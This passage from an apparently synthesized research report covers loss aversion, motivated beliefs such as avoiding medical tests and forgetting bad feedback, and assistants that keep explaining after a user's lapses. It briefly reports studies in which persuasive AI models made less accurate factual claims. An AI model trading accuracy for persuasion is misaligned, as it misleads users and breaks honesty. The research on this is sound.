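Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu proposed a simpler explanation in 2025: many participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries. The instructions had included questions about how each task would pay, and three-quarters of participants got at least one wrong. When Banki and colleagues excluded these people, the median valuations of the mirrors were at or near their true worth, but those of the lotteries were still much as prospect theory predicts.

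In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that this result comes from using the median, not from excluding participants. Among the quarter who made no mistakes on the questions, the *mean* valuation of the mirrors still differed from their true worth in the direction of prospect theory, including in both tasks with losses. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained about as strong as before. He adds that he meant the questions to teach people, not to test them. Participants saw corrections along the way and made far fewer errors by the end, so an early mistake doesn't show that someone was still confused when the tasks began.

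Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 60 people out of 100 value a mirror correctly, while 30 are too cautious and 10 too bold, by similar amounts. The median valuation is then correct, but the mean is off in the cautious direction. In Oprea's data, about three-quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defends the median as a better description of what people do than the mean. Only 3 per cent of participants valued the mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 at close to the mean. He attributes the remaining errors to lingering confusion and random answers. He also notes that in the task with the $10 loss, the choices didn't allow anyone to value the bet at exactly its average, so even someone who calculated perfectly would have seemed to make a small error. That task was one of only two that measured loss aversion.

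Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived loss aversion from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They never presented it as rational or specific to risk. On this reading, complexity helps explain loss aversion rather than replacing it.

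This disagreement is partly about words, since Oprea uses "preference" only for what serves a person's welfare, and Wakker uses it for whatever the person's choices reveal. A reward learner has to predict what the person will do after the choice is explained, and neither definition determines that. If loss aversion works like the perception of temperature, it could be irrational and still persist in someone who understands the odds perfectly.

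### Three ways to detect a poor choice

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, added new data to the dispute, from more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They examined whether existing methods can detect what they call *improvable* choices. A choice is improvable if someone who had the same information as the decision-maker, fully knew the decision-maker's aims and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently.

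They studied two patterns related to loss aversion, but not loss aversion itself, because none of their bets could lose participants money. *Small-stakes risk aversion* is the tendency to refuse favourable bets over small sums, and loss aversion is often used to explain it. The *common ratio effect* is a shift towards the riskier option when the chances of winning are reduced by the same factor for both options. For example, many people prefer $23 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $30. When both chances are divided by five, to a 20 per cent chance of $23 and a 16 per cent chance of $30, more people take the riskier option. Under standard expected-utility theory, their preference should stay the same.

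In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. The sure amount was $1 above the average value of the bet in half of the possible tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about average value would take the safe option half the time. Some tasks carried no risk because every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people still had to calculate that amount.

Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods:

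- *Characterization assessment* checks whether the person understood the options. Participants filled in a table with the chance and the prize for each colour of ticket.
- The *decision confidence* method asks how sure the person is of her choice and treats low confidence as a sign of a poor decision.
- *Pattern matching* is the method that Oprea used. If people make the same choices in riskless tasks, where those choices are plainly wrong, it treats them as errors in the risky tasks too.

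The methods gave conflicting results. People who filled in the table correctly took the safe option over a bet 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent among those who made a mistake, so misunderstanding the options doesn't explain the caution. The gap was larger when choices were grouped by confidence. People took the safe option 43 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78 per cent otherwise, which would suggest that taking the bet was the error. Pattern matching implied that caution was the error, because people also favoured the "safe" option in the riskless tasks.

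None of the three methods is fully reliable. In the riskless tasks, where there is a right answer, the tables failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices. Low confidence can also have many causes. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people why they had been less than certain, and for half of the risky choices the top-rated reason was that they couldn't know what they would receive, which could be true even of a good decision.

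In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) asked people what they had meant by this reason. In 74 per cent of the cases where it ranked first, people said that not knowing how much they would get made them unsure which option they preferred. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence is not a general test for mistakes, and suggest that many of these patterns reflect people's imperfect information about their own preferences. A user like this may know the odds of the coin flip exactly and still be unsure how much she would mind losing $10, which repeating the odds would not tell her.

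### When people know that there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues then tested whether people would still choose similarly in risky and riskless tasks once they stopped confusing the two. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned people to fill in the tables either before or after choosing. In another experiment, 1,200 people saw a format closer to Oprea's, in which a riskless option paid the average of all the tickets in the bag. Half of them also saw a prominent reminder that these tasks involved no risk.

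The table shows how often people took the safe option when the alternative was a bet or its riskless version, and the size of the common ratio effect in percentage points. In every case, someone who cared only about average value would take the safe option 50 per cent of the time and show no common ratio effect.

| Group | Safe option, risky | Safe option, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
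|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables afterwards | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Main experiment, tables first | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Averaged tickets, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Averaged tickets, reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |
| Averaged tickets, no errors on the comprehension questions | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 |

In the riskless tasks (mirrors), both patterns shrink as people understand the tasks better, and they disappear among those who made no errors on the comprehension questions. In the risky tasks, people remain about as cautious as before. Wu had also not found the patterns in mirrors in a separate study with clearer instructions.

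People who saw the reminder still found the riskless tasks hard and chose the smaller payment 27 per cent of the time, but their mistakes no longer leaned much towards the safe option. This counts against the idea that difficulty by itself makes people cautious. A better explanation, suggested by the tables from the main experiment, is that people sometimes mistook a riskless option for a real bet. In about one riskless task in eight, they recorded different payments for different tickets. They then took the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they knew there was no risk.

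In his reply to Banki and colleagues, Oprea had argued that the comprehension questions cleared up people's misunderstandings. But Bernheim and colleagues found that errors on their own comprehension questions predicted later misreadings, even though participants had seen corrections. Oprea had also suggested that people who make such errors are simply inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people without errors should have been less cautious in the risky tasks too. They were less cautious in Oprea's own data, but slightly more cautious in Bernheim and colleagues' data.

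The comparison between people who did and didn't make errors is not randomized, and those who understand instructions well may differ in other ways. But the timing of the tables was random, and filling them in first is the closest match to what an assistant does when it sets out the odds. Doing so cut the rate of wrong choices in the riskless tasks from 24 to 11 per cent, but lowered the share of safe choices in the risky tasks by only about 2 percentage points. The exercise therefore corrected many mistakes but left people's caution almost unchanged, which an information-cost learner would not have predicted.

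This is good evidence that people's ordinary caution about small gambles persists when they understand the odds. The evidence that loss aversion also persists is weaker, because it rests on the disputed results from Oprea's two tasks and on the assumption that people treat bets with losses like bets without them. The two kinds of bet may be more alike than they seem, because in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, someone who expects to take $23 for certain would feel an outcome of $0 as a loss. But none of these studies repeated the experiment with reminders and real losses.

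### A user who still says no

Suppose the assistant explains the coin flip and the user refuses the bet again. If the assistant had thought she was equally likely to be loss averse or to find the odds tiresome to work out, her refusal should raise the probability of loss aversion from 50 to 79 per cent, assuming she took in the explanation. If half of the users who find the odds tiresome would ignore an explanation and refuse anyway, the probability rises only to 61 per cent. The assistant should therefore ask her what she thinks the bet pays before drawing any conclusion from her refusal.

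Even if much of her loss aversion is a mistake, she may be right that she would still dislike the bet after correcting it. Suppose 80 per cent of her extra weight on losses is error and an explanation removes all of that error, which are generous assumptions for the learner. Her weight falls from 2.25 to 1.25, and the coin flip is still worth 6 − 6.25 = −0.25 to her. A user who started with a weight of 1.5 would end up at 1.1, value the bet at +0.50 and probably accept. The assistant can't predict a user's choice from an experiment's average result alone, because the choice depends on how strongly that user weighs losses.

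The assistant would learn more from asking two further questions than from explaining again. It could offer her the mirror, a certain payment of half of $12 minus half of $10. If she knows that the payment is certain and still prefers nothing, she hasn't combined the two amounts correctly, and the assistant should do the sum for her.

It could also add $10 to every outcome, so she chooses between $10 for certain and an even chance of $22 or nothing. The bet still pays $1 more on average, but neither outcome leaves her with less than she has now. If she takes this bet and the mirror but refuses the coin flip, she probably dislikes losses. If she refuses this bet too, she may be cautious about risk in general, or she may already think of the $10 as hers.

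A single answer to each question could be a mistake, so the assistant should vary the amounts and ask again. If she accepts the coin flip at $20 but not at $12, it has learned roughly how much she minds losing and can stop telling her that the bet is worth a dollar.

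## Whether information corrects motivated beliefs

The user who refuses the coin flip accepts what her assistant tells her about the odds. The man with the unopened letter from the clinic may have his facts wrong, so information should help him more. But he can protect a comfortable belief by avoiding the news, giving it too little weight, or forgetting it.

### Refusing free and useful news

If the only drawback of information is the effort of processing it, free news can't make a person worse off on average, because she can ignore it and choose as she would have without it. She may turn down a long report that isn't worth reading, but she would never pay to avoid a useful result that somebody could tell her in one sentence.

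Huntington's disease provides a hard test of this prediction. It is an incurable disorder of the nervous system that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether a person carries the mutation, and the result matters for decisions about work, money and children.

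Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, analysed data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About 7 per cent took it over ten years. The laboratory fee was only $200 to $300, though the required consultations could double the total.

A low rate of testing doesn't prove that participants were avoiding the news, because people put off many useful things, as the employees who gave up their employer's match did. The participants' beliefs are stronger evidence. At visits about nine months apart, an examiner looked for signs of the disease, and participants estimated their chance of carrying the mutation. Among untested participants whose signs left the examiner at least 99 per cent sure that they had the disease, the average estimate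 was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

Many also acted on the optimistic belief. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. People who were uncertain retired at about the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it, although those with the clearest symptoms showed some sign of retiring earlier.

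The examiners did not tell participants their ratings, so some people may simply have missed or misread the signs. The disease can also impair thinking. But people with mild signs also underestimated their risk, and Oster and colleagues see little reason for confusion to consistently make people too hopeful.

Their explanation adapts a theory by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker in which people enjoy looking forward to a good future. An untested person can believe that she is healthy, perhaps by ignoring the signs, but she must then plan her life accordingly. Let p be her true risk of having the disease. A well-planned life is worth 1 unit if she is healthy and 0 if she has the disease. She loses k units if she plans for the wrong future, and w is the weight she gives to looking forward.

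If she stays untested and believes that she is healthy, she gets w from looking forward and can expect (1 − p) − p·k from her life itself. If she takes the test, she can expect (1 + w)·(1 − p). As long as she would otherwise live as if she were healthy, the difference is

value of a free test = p·(k − w)

The table shows this value when k is 0.4.

| Weight on looking forward (w) | 50% risk | 75% risk |
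|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.075 |

A person with a weight of 0 values the test only as a guide to planning. At 75 per cent risk she would already be planning for the disease, so the formula doesn't apply to her and the result is worth less than at 50 per cent. A person with a weight of 0.3 goes on living as if she were healthy, which becomes a worse gamble as her risk rises, so the test becomes more valuable. A person with a weight of 0.5 would pay to avoid a free test, which is the right choice by her own standard.

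In the study, testing was most common among people with the strongest signs, which fits a weight of 0.3 better than a weight of 0. Oster and colleagues acknowledge that a model without the pleasure of looking forward can also produce this pattern if the losses from wrong plans take suitable values, but they argue that such a model can't explain why people are so optimistic about their health.

### Giving bad news less weight

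Someone who does hear the news can still underreact to it. In an information-cost model, how much she learns from a message depends on its clarity, its reliability and what is at stake, but not directly on whether she likes it.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested this with feedback about intelligence and beauty. Participants estimated where they ranked in a group of ten. Each then learned whether she ranked above or below another randomly chosen member, and revised her estimate. A participant who had thought all ten ranks equally likely should have raised her estimate of her chance of being in the top half from 50 to 78 per cent if she learned that she ranked above the other member, and lowered it to 22 per cent if she learned that she ranked below.

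People revised their beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news their revisions were far less predictable and depended little on the strength of the evidence. They also became averse to learning more after bad news. Neither difference appeared when the ranking had nothing to do with personal qualities, so difficulty with the calculation can't explain them.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) measures the bias through people's trust in a source. Participants guess a number, such as how well they did compared with others, choosing it so that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below it. They then get a message that the truth is above their guess, or that it is below. The source either always tells the truth or always lies, and participants say how likely it is to be truthful. Since they thought both answers equally likely, the message gives them no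 reason to change how much they trust its source.

In a replication, participants trusted flattering messages about their performance 8 percentage points more than unflattering ones (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 13), but the author had not preregistered this comparison. Participants also trusted messages that suited their politics 5.7 points more on questions with the original wording. On other political questions the difference was 2 points, which could easily be chance.

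A bias like this can make balanced evidence misleading. Suppose the man with the letter thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is well, and he takes two tests that are each right 80 per cent of the time. One result is good and one is bad, so they cancel out and his estimate should stay at 70 per cent. If he gives the good result full weight but treats the bad one as only 60 per cent reliable, he ends up 86 per cent sure that he is well. Two more tests, again with one good and one bad result, would make him even more confident.

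It is unclear how widespread the bias is. Alexander Coutts compared news about people's own qualities, news about money, and news that was neither good nor bad for them, and found no difference in how they revised their beliefs. People departed from Bayes' rule unevenly in all three cases, so wishful thinking can't fully explain the unevenness. *Belief updating* reports that people responded to good and bad news in the same way when the news was purely financial. That result is compatible with a bias that protects only people's self-image. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, did find a strong asymmetry in responses to feedback, using a control condition designed to isolate the effect of how a signal makes people feel.

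Psychologists have a parallel dispute. In their usual task, people estimate the chance that some event will happen to them, learn how often it happens on average, and estimate again. *Optimism where there is none* reports three versions of this task, with a total of 300 participants, in which people seemed to revise their estimates optimistically even for neutral events. If this finding holds, the task itself can create the appearance of optimism. But Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, failed to replicate it.

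The experiments in which people received feedback about themselves give a learner good reason to allow for this bias, but not to assume that every user has it. A user who doubts bad news may also have sensible reasons to distrust the source.

### Forgetting bad feedback

People forget most of what they learn, and rational inattention can explain much of that, because useless information is rarely worth the effort of remembering. But a bad test result can be at least as useful as a good one, so an information-cost model gives no general reason to expect people to forget it sooner.

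In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave participants an intelligence test and then told them how they had done compared with three others. Good feedback still affected their beliefs a month later. Bad feedback lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded.

People who had done badly were also more likely to say that they couldn't recall the feedback. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) point out in *Selective Memory Equilibrium* that these people had only three things to remember and would have earned more by giving another answer.

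Paying people for accurate beliefs weakened the pattern. This effect alone is also consistent with an information-cost model, since people should try harder to remember when more depends on it, but effort doesn't explain why only the bad feedback faded. The payment's effect suggests that the motive is limited, and that people may give up a comfortable belief when an accurate one is worth more to them.

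More feedback doesn't solve the problem if someone forgets selectively. Suppose the man has a check-up every year for ten years, and five of the results are good. If he remembers all five but only two of the bad results, he will think that about 70 per cent were good. He will think the same after twenty years if the results and his forgetting follow the same pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues show that selective memory can lead in the long run to the same behaviour as unshakeable overconfidence. A reward learner that saw only his choices could therefore have trouble telling whether he forgets bad results or never believed them.

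Managers also seem to stay overconfident despite feedback. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly for large rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to the others. The managers remembered their past performance as better than it was and overestimated their future performance, and those who made one error tended to make the other. Under Gabaix and Laibson's model of poor foresight, we would expect experience to correct such predictions.

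Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for gym members' overconfidence about how often they will go, because members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment stayed about as optimistic after seeing their own attendance records.

### Conspiracy beliefs and conversations with an AI

The strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from research on conspiracy theories. Some psychologists had argued that people believe these theories because they satisfy a need, such as the need to feel in control or to belong, and that evidence therefore has little effect. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

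They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model had instructions to argue against the theory and could respond to the specific evidence the person had given. A comparison group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The dialogues reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

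Later experiments examined why the dialogues worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect depended on evidence. It disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. In another study, the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

A lack of suitable evidence was evidently part of the problem for these people. Most believers have probably never met anyone who knew the details of their theory and had the patience to answer them. The model let them get that information with little effort, and their beliefs moved in the direction expected of an information-cost learner.

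On average, though, participants only partly gave up the belief. A 20 per cent fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which is still more belief than doubt. About a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint. The rest may have needed more evidence, distrusted what they got, or had a motive for resisting it, and an average doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

It is also unclear how many of the beliefs were motivated, because Costello and colleagues chose participants by what they believed and did not measure what each person would lose by giving the belief up. Someone may accept a theory about the moon landings because a video seemed convincing, and she would lose little by giving it up. A person at risk of Huntington's disease would lose far more by giving up the belief that she is healthy.

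The dialogues were also difficult to avoid because they were part of a paid study that participants had agreed to take part in, whereas the man with the letter can leave it on the table. To find out whether motivated believers would seek out such evidence, an experimenter could let people choose between a dialogue about their theory and one of equal length about something else, then compare the choices of people who have more to lose with those of people who have less.

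Participants also said they were more willing to ignore or argue against people who promote the theory, but these were intentions, which people often don't carry out.

Factual claims can also persuade people without correcting them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An assistant that measured its success by how far a user's opinion moved could therefore mistake a large number of doubtful claims for a good explanation. These experiments, too, measured people's opinions and not their later actions.

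### Motives that direct attention

This report has so far treated attention mostly as something that takes effort, and people do ration it sensibly in some settings. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned money only if they did the main one perfectly. They gave the main task all the attention it needed and used whatever capacity was left for the other.

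But Loewenstein and Wojtowicz argue that three kinds of process direct attention. A loud noise attracts it automatically. Goals, memories and beliefs also guide it, as they did for Kahneman's participants. Feelings such as boredom and curiosity are the third kind, and they make things more or less appealing to attend to. Attention can also be pleasant or painful in itself. Looking at an embarrassing photograph of yourself is unpleasant even if you have seen it many times and learn nothing from it.

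A motive can therefore look like an information cost. Suppose that reading the letter from the clinic takes the man 2 units of effort, and that thinking about his health while he reads feels as bad as losing another 5 units. Reading it would bring him a benefit of 4.5 units, so he leaves it closed. A learner that correctly estimates the total burden at 7 units but attributes all of it to effort will predict that a letter half as long would have a burden of 3.5, and that he would read it. In fact the burden would fall only to 6, because the shorter letter would halve the effort but not the discomfort. He would leave even an effortless letter closed, because the 5 units of discomfort would still exceed the benefit.

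Russell Golman and George Loewenstein developed a theory of this kind, in which people care about what they believe and also about how much they have to think about it. A question that a person knows she can't answer attracts her attention. If the subject is pleasant or harmless, she becomes curious and may seek an answer of no practical use. If the subject worries her, she may avoid the question, even when the answer is likely to be good.

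How often investors check their portfolios reflects both effort and motive. Checking takes a few clicks whether the market is rising or falling, but Niklas Karlsson, Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found that investors check less often when it is falling. They called this the ostrich effect.

Easier access to information can even leave people worse informed if it gives them more freedom to choose what to look at. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz suggest this is one reason the internet, which made so much information free, has not produced a much better informed public. People can now fill their time with material that is exciting but teaches them little.

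A learner could separate effort from motive by comparing what people read when the length stays the same but the likely content changes. If a man opens long letters from his clinic when he has been feeling fit, but leaves short ones unopened when he has been out of breath on the stairs, their length isn't what puts him off.

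## Assistants that answer a user's lapse with more explanation

A learner can discover that something other than length makes the man avoid his letters only if it allows for that possibility. An assistant that attributes every error to information-processing costs will respond to a lapse by explaining, and if the user lapses again, it will look for a better explanation.

### How the loop runs

Suppose the gym user's assistant relies on the rational-inattention model that fitted her attendance well. When she stays at home on Monday, the assistant infers that she doubts the benefits of going and explains them. It predicts that she will go 96 per cent of the time from then on, but she stays at home again on Tuesday.

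The model can explain this in two ways. She may not have understood the explanation, in which case the assistant should try a shorter or more vivid one. Or she may have understood it, but a session really isn't worth the effort to her, in which case the assistant should drop the subject.

To see which conclusion the assistant would reach, suppose that just after explaining, it estimates a 60 per cent chance that she understood the explanation and values the sessions, a 30 per cent chance that she didn't understand it, and a 10 per cent chance that she understood it but doesn't value the sessions. Under its model, the first kind of user has a 4 per cent chance of skipping an evening, the second a 77 per cent chance, and the third a 99 per cent chance.

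| What the assistant has seen | Understood, values the sessions | Didn't understand | Understood, doesn't value them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 evenings skipped | under 1% | 58% | 42% |
| 10 evenings skipped | under 1% | 19% | 81% |
| 10 evenings skipped, then a visit | under 1% | 87% | 13% |

The user is impatient and goes to exercise about one evening in four, which is exactly how often she would go if she cared about exercise but hadn't understood the explanation. After a long run of absences, the assistant is ready to give up on exercise, but a single visit convinces it that she cares and hasn't understood. Over the weeks, it becomes almost certain that it needs to explain better.

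A more careful assistant might reason that five different explanations are unlikely to have all failed. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be about 1 in 400. The assistant's only other hypothesis is that she doesn't value exercise, but someone who didn't would go less than one evening in a hundred, so neither hypothesis fits her behaviour.

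Human advisers can do something similar. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "directive-informational" style of counselling, in which the counsellor offers unsolicited facts about the harms of the client's behaviour and uses logic to persuade the client to change. It contrasts this with *motivational interviewing*, in which the counsellor helps clients explore their own reasons for changing.

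### What each mistake costs the user

Repeated explanations take attention from other things, as Conlon's messages did, so a fifth message about exercise may make the user less likely to notice one about an unpaid bill. She may also stop reading. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people came to ignore pop-ups unrelated to what they were doing. If the gym user learns to ignore her assistant's messages about exercise, she will also miss the one that tells her the gym is closing early.

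An impatient user learns nothing from another explanation except that her assistant has noticed she stayed at home, and the explanation may also make her feel guilty. Choi, Kim and colleagues note that repeatedly failing to act on an intention can lower people's confidence and increase their stress. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) write that people often blame their own lack of self-control for the time they spend on social media, even though companies design these services to hold their attention.

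Dropping the goal may harm her more. If she chose a day ahead, she would go 77 per cent of the time instead of 23, and each session is worth 2 units by her long-run standard, so an assistant that gives up on exercise deprives her of about 1.1 units every evening. It is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because once it stops suggesting sessions it no longer learns how she would respond to a different kind of help.

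Some users really don't want to go, and an assistant should leave them alone, but it should ask them first.

### Giving a motive a one per cent chance

The designer can repair the learner by adding the hypothesis that the user is impatient and already knows the facts. Even a very low prior probability is enough if the learner is sure that she took in the explanation. Suppose the prior is 1 per cent, and the alternative is that she was inattentive but now understands. She then skips three evenings in a row. The impatient user skips an evening with probability 0.77 and the newly informed one with probability 0.04, so the probability that she is impatient becomes

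0.01 × 0.77³ / (0.01 × 0.77³ + 0.99 × 0.04³) = 0.99

The posterior probability is 16 per cent after the first skipped evening and 79 per cent after the second. If she goes on the fourth evening, it falls only to about 95 per cent. With a prior of zero, it would stay at zero however many evenings she skipped.

The assistant would stop explaining even if the added hypothesis didn't name the right motive. If the hypothesis is only that something else is keeping her at home, with any attendance rate equally likely, it gives three skipped evenings a probability of one quarter. With the same 1 per cent prior, the hypothesis's own probability would then rise to about 98 per cent. However, such a vague hypothesis wouldn't help the assistant choose what to do instead.

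These figures assume that the user certainly took in the explanation. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an inattentive user didn't, the probability of impatience after three skipped evenings is only 3 per cent, and it will never rise much above that, even after a hundred. An inattentive user who didn't take in the explanation would skip 77 per cent of evenings, just like the impatient user, so further absences don't help to distinguish the two.

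To make progress, the assistant has to check whether she understood the explanation. Suppose it asks questions about different parts of it. Someone who knows the facts answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't guesses correctly 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability that she is impatient after three skipped evenings.

| Questions asked, all answered correctly | Probability that she is impatient |
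|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 96% |

So the assistant learns more from three short questions than from months of attendance records. A designer who thought impatience was common could also start with a higher prior. With a prior of 50 per cent, three skipped evenings would raise the probability of impatience to 77 per cent without any questions.

The calculation also relies on the model's forecast that an explanation would raise attendance as high as 96 per cent. A learner with a more realistic forecast would take much longer to find out that it was wrong. If it expected a rise from 23 to only 34 per cent, the impatient user's attendance would be only slightly below the forecast each week. Even if the learner knew that she had understood the explanation, it would need about 320 evenings on average to go from 1 to 99 per cent confidence that she was impatient.

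The assistant could distinguish inattention from impatience much sooner by asking her to choose a day ahead. An inattentive user would still go 34 per cent of the time, but an impatient one would go 77 per cent. On average, about 24 such evenings would be enough, although poor foresight could produce much the same result.

### Whether language models expect people to be rational

Most current assistants are large language models. Any assumptions they make about people come from training, not from a behavioural model that someone explicitly wrote into them.

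*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models with a large data set of human decisions. When the models simulated or predicted people's choices, their answers were closer to expected-value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to the choices people had made.

An assistant that assumes people are rational could enter the loop even without a theory of attention. It would expect people who know that exercise is good for them to go to the gym, and so infer that a user who stays at home either doesn't know this or doesn't want the benefits. Liu and colleagues point out that people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models' inferences from other people's decisions correlated closely with human judges' inferences, so a user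 may not find it odd when her assistant concludes that she needs more information.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced by newer models. Some later work agrees with them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that simulated participants made decisions closer to optimal than human participants did in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other comparisons in which models followed economic theory more closely than people do. *Position* (2026), which calls for more behavioural testing of AI systems, still cites the paper by Liu and colleagues as evidence that models assume too much rationality. None of this establishes how the newest models would do on the original test.

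Models can also show human-like biases in their own choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) notes that models, like people, give too much weight to small chances when they read descriptions of lotteries. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the question presented the purchase as an indulgence instead of a practical necessity.

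According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people respond in this way because an indulgent setting makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and setting showed both changes. The models therefore made human-like choices without weighing price and quality as people would, so their choices are a poor guide to how people would respond if the price or quality changed. These experiments also tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses like an impatient person could still expect its user to be patient.

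### Simulated people and real experiments

A more direct test is to have a language model simulate the participants in an experiment with a known result. If the model overestimates the effect of information, its simulated participants should respond more strongly to an information treatment than the real ones did.

The large comparisons that Hullman and colleagues review suggest that models overestimate the effects of interventions in general. In one comparison of 156 studies in psychology and management, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human studies had found none, depending on the model. In two of the comparisons, the models' predictions correlated with the true effects but overestimated their size.

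*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examined the gap between what people believe and what they do, using a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a personal profile. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants worked to have up to eight trees planted.

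The models' answers matched individual participants about as well as ordinary regression did. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the regressions, and their largest errors were on the tree-planting task. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with how much they did in that task. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji prompted the model to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour.

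The gym user's assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it expects her to go because she now believes in exercise. Li and Ji tried to correct this mistake by telling the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This reduced the error in the tree-planting task by 2 points for a message about the scientific consensus. It made almost no difference for a message about a social trend, and it increased the error by 8 points for an exercise where people wrote a letter as their future selves. A designer therefore can't rely on a sentence of general advice to fix an assistant's predictions.

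Making the simulated answers more realistic does not necessarily help either. When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar people, individual answers improved, but the estimated effects got worse in 8 of 9 cases. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which made simulated answers more accurate even for studies the models had not seen. This approach is promising, but a designer would still have to check predicted effects separately.

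A more recent test counts against the idea that language models always overrate information. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change or accepted that it was happening. Real participants' beliefs about other people changed by 0.351 standard deviations, but simulated participants' beliefs changed by only 0.065. Shao and colleagues found no sign that the model overestimated the information's effects, although they decided to emphasise the belief result only after seeing the data.

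The model also seemed to predict people's intentions well, with estimates close to the human results on three of four measures. But the information changed intentions so little that a forecast of no change would have passed the same test. Shao and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4's published predictions for 70 American survey experiments. By their criterion, 58 predictions matched the human result, but a forecast of no effect would also have matched in 42 of those cases.

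Some of Li and Ji's 11 interventions, such as the letters and messages about social norms, aren't purely informational. But neither they nor Shao and colleagues tested early decisions, defaults, deposits or prices, so their results can't show whether a model overrates explanations *compared with* those alternatives. Researchers could test this by asking models to predict the results of experiments like the one at Roshan, where a default had a far larger effect than information. The results would need to be unpublished, because a model may remember famous ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of Shao and colleagues' two experiments in all 20 attempts, though it could not recall the figure that participants had seen.

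### Assistants that reworded, counselled and asked

The escalating loop is a prediction from the gym learner's model. The closest trials of real assistants changed how a system talked to its users, but didn't test what happens when it explains again after each lapse.

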